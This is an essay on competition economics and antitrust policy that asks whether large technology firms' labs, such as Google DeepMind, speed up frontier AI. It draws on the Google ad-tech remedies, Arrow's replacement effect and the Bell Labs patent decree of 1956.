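# Whether large technology firms' research labs speed up frontier AI, and what follows for competition policy

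## The argument about large labs and the terms needed to judge it

A corporate research lab is a research organisation that a company funds with income from other products. The best-known example is Bell Labs, which the American telephone monopoly financed for much of the twentieth century. The most prominent in artificial intelligence is Google DeepMind, whose parent company earns most of its money from advertising. Economists have long disagreed about how much such labs depend on the size and security of the companies behind them. The disagreement now has practical consequences because authorities in the United States and Europe have pressed Google to sell parts of its business. A breakup could slow AI down if large, protected profits fund research that nobody else would, or speed it up if firms of that size mostly keep researchers and inventions away from others.

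The dispute concerns frontier AI research, meaning work that extends what the most capable AI systems can do. Adding an existing model to a search page or a phone does not count. "Large technology firms" here means Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent AI labs because none of these firms owns them, though both rely on several of them for money and computing power.

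### The case for leaving large labs whole

The argument starts from market power, the ability to keep prices or profits above the competitive level for a sustained time. Rivals cannot quickly compete away the profits of a firm that has it, so the firm can spend some of them on research that may pay off in fifteen years or never. Its lab can hire more of the best researchers and give them more computing power than a smaller company could afford, and the researchers make more progress together than they would separately. On this argument, breaking up the parent company slows the research by taking away the profits or scattering the researchers.

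Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, applied this reasoning to Google in *Would breaking up Google really do any good?* in January 2023. The US Department of Justice had just sued the company over its software for placing advertisements on websites, and wanted it to spin off that business. Google kept about 30% of the advertising money that passed through its system, and Smith allowed that part of this might be a fee for solving a problem Google itself had created. But Google also published more top-tier AI papers than any university, and he thought "moderately cheaper internet ads" were not worth giving up an American lead in AI. CSIS's *It's the Perfect Time to Break Up Google's Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2023), a commentary from a Washington think tank, made the opposite case the same week.

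Smith drew on three companies. He argued that monopoly profits and a stable organisation let Bell's researchers take on long, speculative projects, and that after the government broke the company up in the 1980s, the inventions stopped coming and American telecoms eventually fell behind China's Huawei. He saw the opposite danger in Intel, which grew complacent in its dominance of server processors and neglected low-power chips, contract manufacturing and the graphics processors on which AI now runs. He feared that Google was becoming complacent too, with AI work that was still "fairly academic". His model was Microsoft, which the Justice Department first wanted to split before settling in 2001 for orders about its behaviour. After some lean years, Microsoft put money into research, became a major cloud provider and backed OpenAI. Smith concluded that a court should order Google to stop any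 unlawful practices and keep a breakup as a fallback.

Three companies are a small sample, and we can't observe what each would have done under the other policy. By Smith's own account, Microsoft reached the frontier of AI by financing an outside lab. Its example is much better evidence that a rich firm's money helps than that the researchers have to work inside the firm.

Smith's recommendation also has a drawback that he passes over quickly. A successful conduct order lowers a monopoly's protected profits, as it is meant to. If those profits pay for the research, the order also cuts the research budget, and its effect on that budget differs from a forced sale's only in size. Smith replies that Google would still have plenty of money, which may well be right but is a judgement about amounts. A conduct order does, however, preserve the organisation.

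Hillebrandt (2024), in *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wanted regulators to review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, then a London start-up, and its April 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI group. No competition authority had examined the purchase, because the usual thresholds for review depend on revenue and DeepMind had little. Hillebrandt also wanted regulators to consider undoing both steps, partly because the merger had reduced competition for researchers and left outside partners with fewer labs to work with. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had written that pooling the staff and backing them with Google's computers "will significantly accelerate our progress in AI", a passage that Colbourn (2023) quoted the same day in *Merger of DeepMind and Google Brain*. Google DeepMind (2023) also promised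 faster progress in its own announcement.

These proposals would split the company in quite different ways. Selling the advertising exchange would reduce Google's income but leave its research teams intact. Separating DeepMind from Google would keep the researchers together but end their access to the parent company's profits and computers. Undoing the 2023 merger would divide the researchers but could leave both teams inside Google. Anyone who claims that "breaking up Google" would slow AI has to say which proposal they mean, because evidence about one is poor evidence about the others.

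Critics of the large labs have several replies:

- A rich firm can hoard talent, employing researchers partly to keep them from rivals, at a cost to what they would have produced elsewhere.
- Its pay offers raise the price of researchers for everybody, so some start-ups never hire the people they need.
- It may sit on an invention that would displace a product it already earns from, as critics say Google did with its chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

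### What competition law forbids and what a court can order

In the United States, a company may legally hold a monopoly, charge high prices and compete aggressively, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. A company violates Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main statute on single-firm conduct, only when it gains or keeps a monopoly by unreasonable methods. Courts look closely at whether the practice has a legitimate business justification. Section 1 of the same act covers agreements between firms, and Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers mergers.

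These rules are based on the view that competition, in the Department of Justice's words, "stimulates product and process innovation". Those who argue for large labs are therefore arguing that frontier AI is an exception, or at least that applying the general rule to it has a drawback.

An American court must find that Google violated antitrust law before it can impose a remedy; large profits or a strong lab are not enough to justify splitting the firm. A structural remedy splits the firm or makes it sell a part, while a conduct remedy orders it to change its behaviour. Compulsory licensing is a conduct remedy that requires the firm to let others use its patents or technology, free or at a set price. The government and the firm can also settle through a consent decree, a set of binding obligations that a court approves. Bell's 1956 settlement was a consent decree whose licensing terms let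 other companies use Bell Labs' inventions cheaply.

In the suit that prompted Smith's essay, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. The government asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange and the tool websites use to offer ad space. *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (ABC News, 2026) reports that she refused on 2 September 2026 to break the business up. She instead ordered Google to let rival exchanges connect to that tool on the same terms as its own, and to stop favouring its own exchange when routing advertisers' bids. Montoya, a critic of the ruling, notes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026) that the orders last six years, while the government wanted fifteen. A year before Brinkema's refusal, another judge had refused to make Google sell its Chrome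 browser in a separate case about search.

Smith thus got roughly the outcome he had recommended, though the judge had her own reasons. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her as calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed". In Montoya's account, she worried about the complexity of a split and the lack of a committed buyer, and she counted AI as something that could "threaten the stability and growth" of the advertising market. She was considering AI as a source of upheaval in advertising, whereas Smith was concerned that a breakup might damage AI research, which he treated as a public benefit. The European Commission, however, looked at the same conduct and said that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

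### Three meanings of "faster"

In a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology about the Pentagon's access to AI, Dakota Foster and Zachary Arnold asked whether a sector of smaller companies would be more or less innovative than one dominated by giants. They pointed to data, computing power and talent as the inputs that large firms control, but left the question open. "More innovative" can mean at least three things, and an industry can do well on one and badly on another.

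One meaning is that discoveries come sooner, so that some lab, anywhere, has a given method or capability earlier than any lab would have had it if the industry were divided differently. This is hard to judge because nobody has observed that other industry, and easier comparisons are no substitute. In his promise, Pichai compared a merged team with two separate ones within a single company, leaving out what the rest of the field would do with researchers Google did not employ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, found that the best score on its index of AI capability grew almost twice as fast in the two years from about April 2024 as in the two years before. That finding compares the field only with its own past. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so it cannot simply be attributed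 to who owned the labs.

"Speeding up" can also mean that discoveries reach users sooner, in which case the delay between invention and release matters as much as the date of the invention. Suppose a dominant firm would make a discovery in year four but hold it back for three years to protect an existing product, while a divided industry would make it in year five and release it a year later. The dominant firm would make the discovery a year earlier, but users would get the product in year seven instead of year six. A corporate lab's great inventions are evidence about the date of discovery, while a product left on the shelf is evidence about the delay, so people who cite them can both be right without answering each other's point.

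The field may also explore more approaches. Breadth is the number of different lines of research that have serious funding at one time, compared with the number there would be if the same labs were owned differently. It is unclear whether concentrated ownership raises or lowers that number. A rich lab can fund several lines at once, and separate companies chasing the same customers may all copy the leader. Breadth affects later speed because a field that already has alternatives recovers sooner if the favoured method stalls. A few years of very rapid progress along one line therefore cannot settle whether large firms' labs speed up frontier AI.

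Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. If the gaps between the leading labs are similarly short, losing any one lab might delay progress by months rather than years. This inference is uncertain because followers may be quick only when another lab has gone first.

### The leading labs in December 2026

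Smith wrote in 2023 that Google was probably the most important engine of American AI research. By late 2026 it shared the lead with two independent labs. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated the frontier until recently, and expects Anthropic and Google to pull away. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, also sees a two-way race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best public models tied in November at about 174 on Epoch AI's index.

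Parekh looks at what the models can do, while Pejic asks who can keep paying for them. Google can draw on its own chips, its own cloud and a huge base of users, while OpenAI's operating losses in the third quarter were 24 times Anthropic's. But Google has not always been near the top on model scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked it seventh among labs in early September, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI. That ranking is three months old, which is a long time in this field, but it shows that having a large parent with protected profits does not guarantee a lab the lead.

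The success of independent labs is weaker evidence against the argument for large firms than it first appears, because Anthropic, for one, got a good part of its funding from the firms whose profits are in dispute. In November it raised $107 billion from investors, rather than from a protected product of its own, through its stock-market listing and a private share sale alongside it. At the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). The two had together invested about $41 billion before the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing as showing $141 billion raised in all. If both figures count the same money, Amazon and Google supplied about 29% of it.

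Microsoft similarly held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, though later funding may have diluted that share. Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic while building their own models, according to Lu (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. Anthropic's prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, thinks the large firms hold these stakes to hedge their internal AI work, and stop short of control only because control would raise concerns.

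Counting companies is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated the research is. Anthropic chooses its own research and competes with Google for customers, but some of its funding comes from Google, which also funds DeepMind. If a court ruling cut deeply into Google's advertising profits, Google could have less to spend on both labs. Separating DeepMind from Google would not change Google's stake in Anthropic.

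## How market power changes the reward for research

A company may have plenty of money for research and little reason to spend it. Google's advertising profits could pay for a great deal of AI work, but a profit-seeking firm also considers how much it would gain if a project succeeded. Market power changes that gain in several ways, not all of which encourage research. Economists have argued about the net effect since the 1940s.

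### Schumpeter's case for large firms

The economist Joseph Schumpeter rejected perfect competition as an ideal. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he wrote that the trail of progress led "precisely to the doors of the large concerns" (quoted in Shapiro, *Competition and Innovation*, 2012). He argued that an economy that uses its resources as well as possible at every moment may still grow more slowly than one that does not, because firms invest in the hope of gaining some temporary market power.

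Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, lists reasons why large or dominant firms might do more research. They can afford big projects and can pay for them from their own funds, without having to convince an outside investor who understands the work less well. A firm with established customers and a reputation also has less to fear from imitators, so it expects to keep more of what an invention earns.

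Only the point about imitators concerns the reward for research; the others concern access to money. Shapiro thinks the financing argument is much weaker today, now that venture capital and other capital markets are so well developed. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing supports his view, although Amazon and Google were among its earlier backers.

Schumpeter's argument is easy to overextend, since by Shapiro's account he did not favor entrenched monopolies. He described new technologies replacing old ones through "creative destruction", and a firm whose position is safe whatever it does does not face that threat. The evidence on firm size is also mixed. A survey by Wesley Cohen, which Shapiro draws on, found that research spending within an industry usually rises in proportion to firm size, while the number of innovations rises more slowly. Larger firms also devote a greater share of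 their effort to small improvements and cheaper processes. This makes commercial sense, because a firm that makes more units saves more from the same cut in unit cost.

### Why a secure monopolist gains less from an invention

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares how much two inventors could gain from a cheaper way of making an existing product. One is a monopolist that nobody can challenge, and the other licenses the method to a competitive industry for a royalty on each unit.

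Suppose the number of units sold is 100 minus the price in dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. The monopolist charges $80, sells 20 units and earns $400. If an invention lowers the unit cost to $50, the monopolist's best price is $75 and its profit rises to $625, a gain of $225. In the competitive industry, the price is $60 and buyers take 40 units. The inventor can charge a royalty of $10 on each unit, earning $400. Arrow proved that the inventor in the competitive industry always gains more than the monopolist, given constant unit costs and ordinary demand.

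The reason is clearest with a much bigger invention that lowers the unit cost to $10. The best price is then $55 in both cases, and the invention yields a profit of $2,025. The independent inventor gains the full amount, but the monopolist was already earning $400, so it gains only $1,625. Economists call this the replacement effect. A dominant firm gains less from a new product than an outsider does because the product displaces profits the firm already earns.

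People who cite the replacement effect against Google tend to leave out that the effect shrinks relative to the prize as the invention gets bigger. The gap between the outsider's gain and the monopolist's grows with the size of the invention, but it can never exceed the monopolist's original profit. The outsider's gain was 78% larger than the monopolist's for the small invention and only 25% larger for the big one. If frontier AI turns out to be worth many times as much as search advertising, the search revenue Google could lose would be fairly small compared with the reward.

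Arrow's result concerns cost reductions, but AI labs mostly create new products, and *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking of incentives can reverse for new products. A company that owns both the old product and the new one can set their prices together, whereas an outsider with only the new one has to compete against the old. In the paper's model, the monopolist has the stronger incentive whenever the new product is better than the old one.

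Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent. If newcomers could enter with their own inventions, he regarded a temporary monopoly as "more nearly competitive than monopolistic". His theorem therefore covers far fewer firms than are commonly called monopolies.

### What changes when an outsider can enter

An example with made-up figures shows how much a monopolist's reward for research depends on entry. The monopolist makes a profit of 100 a year. If it brings out a new product, it earns 120 from the old and new products together. If an outsider brings the product out instead, the monopolist's profit falls to 40 and the outsider earns 50.

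When no outsider can enter, the monopolist gains 20 from the invention, the difference between 120 and 100. An outsider would gain 50 if it could enter. This is the replacement effect again. If the outsider can enter, however, the monopolist can no longer count on its 100. It now compares 120 with 40, so the invention is worth 80 to it, more than the 50 it is worth to the outsider.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this pre-emption incentive in 1982. It is stronger than the outsider's incentive whenever a single owner would earn more from both products than two competitors would earn in total. Here a single owner would earn 120, while two competitors would earn 90 in total because competition passes some of the profit on to customers.

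The monopolist gains 80 from the research only if the outsider would otherwise make the invention. If the research costs either firm 30, the outsider would go ahead, so the monopolist has good reason to invent first. If it costs 60, the outsider would lose money and so wouldn't do the research. The monopolist would then gain only 20, so it wouldn't do the research either. As long as both firms face the same costs, the incentive to pre-empt in this example never leads to an invention that the outsider would not have made. It can change who makes the invention, and may bring it forward if the monopolist spends more to be first.

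A firm may also want to own an invention without bringing it to market. Suppose the new product would lower the monopolist's total profit from 100 to 95. The monopolist would still pay up to 60 for the invention and leave it unused, because that would keep its profit at 100 instead of letting it fall to 40. AT&T's withheld products and Google's delayed chatbot raise the question of how often this happens.

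Gilbert and Newbery also made the stronger claim that a monopolist that is worse at research than its rivals could still outspend them and win the patent race. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that this depends on an unstated assumption that patents can't be transferred afterwards. If firms can trade patents, the more efficient entrant always wins the race. In the example, an outsider with the invention would accept anything above 50 for it and the monopolist would pay up to 80, so both would gain from a sale at a price in between. The monopolist's profits then reward research through the price it pays for the invention, even if it has no large lab of its own.

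How strongly a dominant firm pre-empts its rivals also depends on how predictable the research is. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* places Gilbert and Newbery's model among those in which the outcome of spending is certain and even a tiny lead keeps a rival out. In other models of the period, past research does not affect a firm's chance of making the discovery today, so no firm can pull ahead and they all compete hard until one succeeds.

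Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that a dominant firm facing uncertain research may prefer to collect its existing profits while they last. Baker cites her and thinks this may describe how Nintendo behaved towards Sega in video games. He adds that pre-emption is unlikely to matter much if the dominant firm already has competitors, cannot block every plausible route to the invention, or would be slow to reach it even with a head start.

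### Who can profit from basic research

The examples so far assume that a firm can sell what it invents. Basic research is harder to sell because its main use is in further research, often by other people. Arrow gave the example of a scientist who finds that a metal resists high heat. Other inventors may then test related metals, and in principle they owe the scientist something, but no workable patent law could make them all pay. Benefits to people who didn't pay for the research are called spillovers, and they bring the lab no revenue even though society gains from them.

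Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that a firm with many product lines has a better chance of using a basic discovery, because nobody can predict where such a discovery will be useful.

Suppose a project costs 30 and is worth 200 to society. A firm will fund it only if it can capture more than 15% of that benefit. A firm that can capture 25% earns 50 and funds the project, while one that can capture only 10% would earn 20 and turns it down, so society loses a net benefit of 170.

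This supports the case for companies with many businesses rather than for monopoly as such. A monopolist with one narrow product might capture 10% of a discovery's value, while a company that faces rivals in a dozen markets might capture 25% by using the discovery in all of them. The broad firm still needs some protection from imitators, through secrecy, patents or a head start, because competitors who copied everything at once would leave it with nothing. Arrow accepted that a monopolist might keep more of an invention's value, and called this the "only ground" for thinking that monopoly gives a better incentive to invent.

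He added that the firm must deduct the profits the invention displaces. If the firm that captures 50 also loses 25 on its older products, its net gain is 25 and it turns the project down after all.

The example supports public funding at least as well. A government could pay the whole 30 and give the results away, or top up the narrow firm's 20 with a grant of a little over 10. In AI, it could provide some of this support by funding computing power. Arrow favoured funding from government or other non-profit bodies because charging for knowledge reduces its use. A corporate lab's results reach everyone only if the company publishes them. Patents are a common way to let inventors capture more of the value of their inventions, but Boldrin, Correa Allamand and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Competition and Innovation* and concluded that patents hold innovation back.

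Arrow saw one advantage in large companies. Research is risky, and nobody will sell insurance against its failure, since an insured inventor would have less reason to try. A large company running many projects, each small compared with its revenue, can act as its own insurer, though Arrow called this an imperfect solution. He also doubted that research needed to happen inside firms at all, because he thought individual talent mattered much more than the organisation.

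Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, later called his own paper and Arrow's "period pieces", written when economists were only beginning to study how technology advances. But some more recent evidence supports the point about breadth. Brookings' *The consequences of cutting corporate R&D budgets* summarises a study of why companies have withdrawn from science. One reason was that they had narrowed their range of businesses. The other was increased global competition, which was associated with less investment in science and more attention to exploiting what firms already knew. The second finding supports Schumpeter's side, at least for the kind of long-range research for which people praise Bell Labs.

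### The inverted U and its critics

There are good arguments on both sides, so economists turned to data. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues produced the most influential estimate in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), using data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They grouped the companies into 17 industries, which gave them 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital, so an industry with no margin scores 1.

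Patenting rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, equivalent to a 5% margin, and then fell, forming an upside-down U. The peak was close to the median, so many industries fell on each side. Because a successful invention can reduce competition, the researchers also used policy changes that had little to do with innovation, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found the same shape. It also appeared when they used research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

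Aghion and colleagues explain the curve with a model of a two-firm industry. The firm with better technology earns, say, 100 and the laggard earns nothing. When the two are level, each earns 50 if they collude fully and nothing if they compete fully. Pulling ahead therefore adds 50 to a firm's profit under full collusion and 100 under full competition. Competition thus gives level firms a stronger reason to innovate, which the researchers call the escape-competition effect. But it reduces a laggard's immediate gain from catching up, from 50 under full collusion to nothing under full competition.

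The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how many industries have evenly matched firms and how many have a leader and a laggard. Where competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to innovate, so most industries stay level and more competition increases innovation. Where competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead. Most industries then have a laggard that is discouraged from innovating, and more competition reduces innovation.

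Later tests have not settled the question. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, repeated the test with publicly traded American manufacturers, using exchange-rate movements to isolate the effect of competition. He found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, with no hump. He suggests the results differed because British manufacturing rivals were closer to each other in technology than American ones. He found support for this in the data, but allows that differences between the samples might also explain the results.

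Baker objects that some industries have more good ideas left to pursue than others, and that the British study could correct for this only in very broad categories. He prefers to compare the same industry under monopoly and under competition. Tobacco was a monopoly in both the United States and Britain around the start of the twentieth century, but in different decades, and in each country technology improved faster when the industry was competitive.

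Shapiro objects on different grounds that this literature often treats "more competition" as "more copying". Rapid copying unsurprisingly discourages inventors, and competition authorities don't normally try to increase it. He points out that average margins in the British data mostly lay between zero and 10%. A firm with the kind of protected profits at issue in the Google cases would be far out on the low-competition side, where the curve implies that more competition raises innovation. This inference deserves little weight because it applies an average for whole industries to one company.

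The evidence that Shapiro finds more convincing comes from the many studies he reviews in which competition made firms more efficient, including one of American concrete producers. He deliberately counts better management and the spread of good practice as innovation. These studies are good evidence that competition improves the running of a concrete plant, but much weaker evidence on whether it brings forward a discovery in machine learning.

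### Which assumptions fit AI

Baker and Shapiro both think Schumpeter and Arrow are compatible, because the two were concerned with competition at different times. Firms that face competition before an invention have a reason to invent something that lets them escape it, but competition afterward reduces what they can earn from the invention. Baker illustrates both effects with the American car market of the 1970s. Nissan and Toyota faced many competitors and tried to get away from them by building better small cars, while the three big American firms were under less pressure and made little profit on small cars anyway. Nissan and Toyota might have invested less if they had expected the American firms to fight back hard.

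Shapiro analyzes how competition affects innovation by asking whether an inventor can win profitable sales from rivals, keep the benefit, and draw on the complementary assets it needs. He applies this to the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme replacement treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The Federal Trade Commission let the merger stand in 2004, and its chairman noted that economists had found no general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro replies that no such link was necessary, because a merger of the only two rivals in a line of research probably weakens the incentive to innovate. He argues that the companies should have had to show that something else offset this effect.

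The difference in timing matters for the Google cases because more competition in advertising technology would lower Google's current profits but would not by itself lower what it could earn from a better AI model. In the earlier example, if a court order cut the monopolist's existing profit from 100 to 80 and left its profit after innovating at 120, its gain from innovating would double from 20 to 40. In practice, the profit after innovating might fall too, since Google also earns money from AI by using it in search and advertising. A smaller income could still reduce the research budget, depending on how easily the company could raise money elsewhere.

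Newer labs have entered frontier AI and matched or overtaken Google, so Google is far from Arrow's secure monopolist in this field, whatever its position in search. Gilbert and Newbery's predictable race is also a poor fit, because Google could not block every route into the field and its early research lead did not keep others out. Showalter and Edelson, in *Captured Innovation*, argue that Google developed much of the technology behind large language models but made limited use of it until a competitor entered. A firm would behave in roughly this way if its gain from innovating had suddenly risen from 20 to 80.

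Competitors also copy results quickly, as the short lag of open-weight models suggests. Research is divided on how easy copying changes the effect of competition on innovation. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, easier copying keeps rivals close together and raises the level of competition that produces the most innovation. But in a 2005 study of Korean manufacturing cited by Shapiro, Lee found that where inventors had trouble keeping the benefits of their research, more concentrated industries did more of it, so a large market share seemed to make up for weak protection.

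An AI lab that expects competitors to match its model within months may work faster to stay ahead, or it may decide that a costly new line of research isn't worth starting. Baker argues that incentives to innovate can stay strong under rapid imitation as long as the inventor keeps some of the benefit and badly wants to get ahead of its competitors. The leading labs' heavy spending fits his view better so far, though it is little evidence of what happened to slower, more basic projects, which the labs may have turned down.

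Entry may not stay this open. Few companies can raise the money now needed to compete at the frontier, and several of the large technology firms supply the computing power that newcomers need. If a dominant firm could deny rivals such an input, which competition lawyers call foreclosure, those rivals would be less able to innovate, and the dominant firm, no longer threatened by them, would have much less reason to innovate itself.

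## Bell Labs before and after two antitrust settlements

AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, controlled about 85% of local telephone lines, and rivals that made telephones or carried long-distance calls had to connect to them. It also owned Bell Labs, arguably the most inventive industrial laboratory of its time. The government sued AT&T twice for shutting out rivals. The first case ended in 1956 with an order that let other companies use AT&T's patents but did not break it up. The second ended in a breakup that took effect in 1984. Economists have measured what happened to invention after each settlement, so some of the claims about large labs can be checked against data.

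### How telephone customers paid for research

AT&T was the parent company of the Bell System. Its operating companies ran the local telephone service, its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. Because the operating companies bought only from Western Electric, it held more than 90% of the equipment market.

Regulators set AT&T's prices so that it would recover its costs and earn a permitted return on the money it had invested. Suppose a telephone company has invested $2 billion in wires and exchanges, regulators allow it a 6% return, and its running costs are $900 million, including $20 million for research. It may collect $1,020 million from its customers. If it cancels half the research, its costs fall by $10 million, but the amount it may collect falls by the same sum at the next price review, so shareholders benefit from the cut only until then.

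Under such rules, research costs the owners very little, though a successful cost-saving invention also earns them less than it would earn an unregulated firm. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, give this as a reason AT&T had little incentive to cut its research. People who cite Bell Labs as proof of what monopoly profits can do tend to miss this point. The lab's income was remarkably steady and worked rather like a small tax on telephone calls.

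Bell Labs grew with the telephone business. It employed 6,000 people in 1950, a third of them scientists and engineers, who made up about 1% of the country's total. It had 10,000 staff in 1955 and 15,000 in 1965, while AT&T's revenue rose from $3.2 billion in 1950 to $11 billion in 1965. The Bell System as a whole spent 2–3% of its revenue on research and development each year from 1966 to 1982.

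When AT&T founded the lab in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would matter for telephones, so it hired widely. Harold Arnold, the first head of research, included physiology, psychology and meteorology among his department's subjects. This approach fits Nelson's later theory that a company with many uses for knowledge can justify looking for it in unlikely places. Bell's researchers invented the transistor in 1947, the solar cell in 1954 and the Unix operating system in 1969. They also developed information theory, the mathematics of how much information a signal can carry, in 1948. Four people on the staff in 1950 later won Nobel Prizes in physics.

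Much of this work went unused inside the company. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator, investigated AT&T in 1934, it found that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them. Some waste is normal in research, and an unused patent may describe a bad idea, but it also stops other people from trying that idea. The 1956 settlement removed that obstacle.

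### The settlement that opened Bell's patents

In January 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing manufacturers. AT&T sought help from the Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research. The department asked for a delay during the Korean War, and later argued that a split would harm national security. According to Showalter and Edelson, none of the government's staff on the case supported a settlement that left Western Electric with AT&T, and AT&T wrote the consent decree itself. The government accepted it on 24 January 1956.

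The decree obliged AT&T to license all its existing patents free of charge. It had previously asked for 1–6% of the sale price of a licensee's product. For later patents it could charge reasonable royalties. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse got nothing new because they already exchanged patents with Bell. AT&T also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. A congressional subcommittee that reviewed the decree in 1959 called it "devoid of merit" as a cure for monopoly, since Western Electric was still the operating companies' exclusive supplier.

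The 1956 decree was useful to economists because it changed the patent rules without changing the structure of the industry. It required Bell to license 7,820 patents without royalties, or 1.3% of all American patents in force. About 58% of them had their main use outside telecommunications, in industries where Bell supplied technology but did not sell products.

Watzinger and colleagues counted citations to see whether other inventors built on these patents more often once they were free. An inventor has to cite the earlier patents that a new one builds on, even when using them costs nothing. The researchers used Bell patents from before the 1949 lawsuit, to avoid any that AT&T might have filed with the case in mind. They matched 4,533 of these to about 70,000 patents belonging to others, with the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949.

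Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups of patents at almost the same rate. That year AT&T offered to license all its patents at reasonable royalties, and in 1955 the Bell patents began to receive more citations than the other group. The gap closed around 1960, by which time the average Bell patent in the sample had expired.

Other companies cited each freed Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the estimated 0.115 times without the decree. That is about one citation every seven and a half years instead of one every nine. Across all the freed patents, it comes to roughly 940 extra citations in six years.

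Newcomers accounted for most of the increase. Citations rose by 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, whom the researchers defined as having filed their first patent within the past ten years and held fewer than ten patents before 1949. They rose by about 6% among older and larger companies, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Newcomers had probably found it harder to get a licence before, because Bell preferred to swap patents and they had few to offer.

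The decree is the most likely cause of this pattern, because companies that already had access to Bell's patents did not start citing them more. These were the three companies that the decree left out and International Telephone and Telegraph, which together supplied 12% of all citations to the patents. A sudden growth of interest in Bell's fields would probably have increased their citations too.

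The researchers found no gain in telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit. Anyone could now make a telephone to Bell's designs, but the operating companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric. A witness told Congress that the patents were useless to a manufacturer with "no market in which you can sell the product".

These percentages come from the working paper. The published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), again found a lasting increase in innovation, again only outside telecommunications. The working paper valued the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion, while the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), gives $5.8 billion. Both figures are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that nobody would have made the new inventions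 without the freed patents. Another draft by the same researchers put the increase in citations at only 7%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The working paper's bolder result deserves more caution. In narrow technical fields that contained at least one freed patent, other companies filed 25% more patents than expected between 1955 and 1960, and the gap kept growing. But those fields already averaged nearly ten patents a year, against about two elsewhere. The estimate assumes that without the decree both kinds of field would have added the same number of patents. Based on the paper's averages, patenting grew by about 31% in the fields with freed patents and 24% in the others, a far smaller difference.

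AT&T kept its lab open and went on hiring. It built on its own earlier patents somewhat less often, but this decline was much smaller than the increase among other companies. Because AT&T could no longer enter other industries, it devoted a larger share of its patents to telephone equipment. A conduct remedy can evidently change what a lab works on without shrinking it, at least when regulated prices cover the lab's costs.

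### How the transistor spread

Other companies could license the transistor before the decree. The transistor, a small device that switches or amplifies an electric current, replaced the vacuum tube, which was bulky and often burned out. Bell's researchers announced it in 1948. In 1952, while the government's lawsuit was still pending, AT&T offered a standard licence to any company that would pay a $25,000 advance on royalties.

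Bell also taught its customers how to make transistors. More than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium in April 1952, and over 30 companies then bought licences. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, was one of the engineers who took Bell's course. Sony, then a struggling young firm, took a licence in 1953, and its 1957 pocket radio sold more than 1.5 million units. Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal, a Bell researcher, to work out how to mass-produce transistors.

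*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) compared citations to the transistor patents with citations to similar patents from other owners. Once licensing began, inventors built on the transistor patents much more often, especially in distant technological fields. Companies that had attended the symposia increased their use the most relative to their usual patenting, but inventors who had not attended produced most of the extra patents. In a similar comparison, Watzinger and colleagues estimated the increase at 52%, but they warn against taking this number at face value because no ordinary patent is a good match for the transistor.

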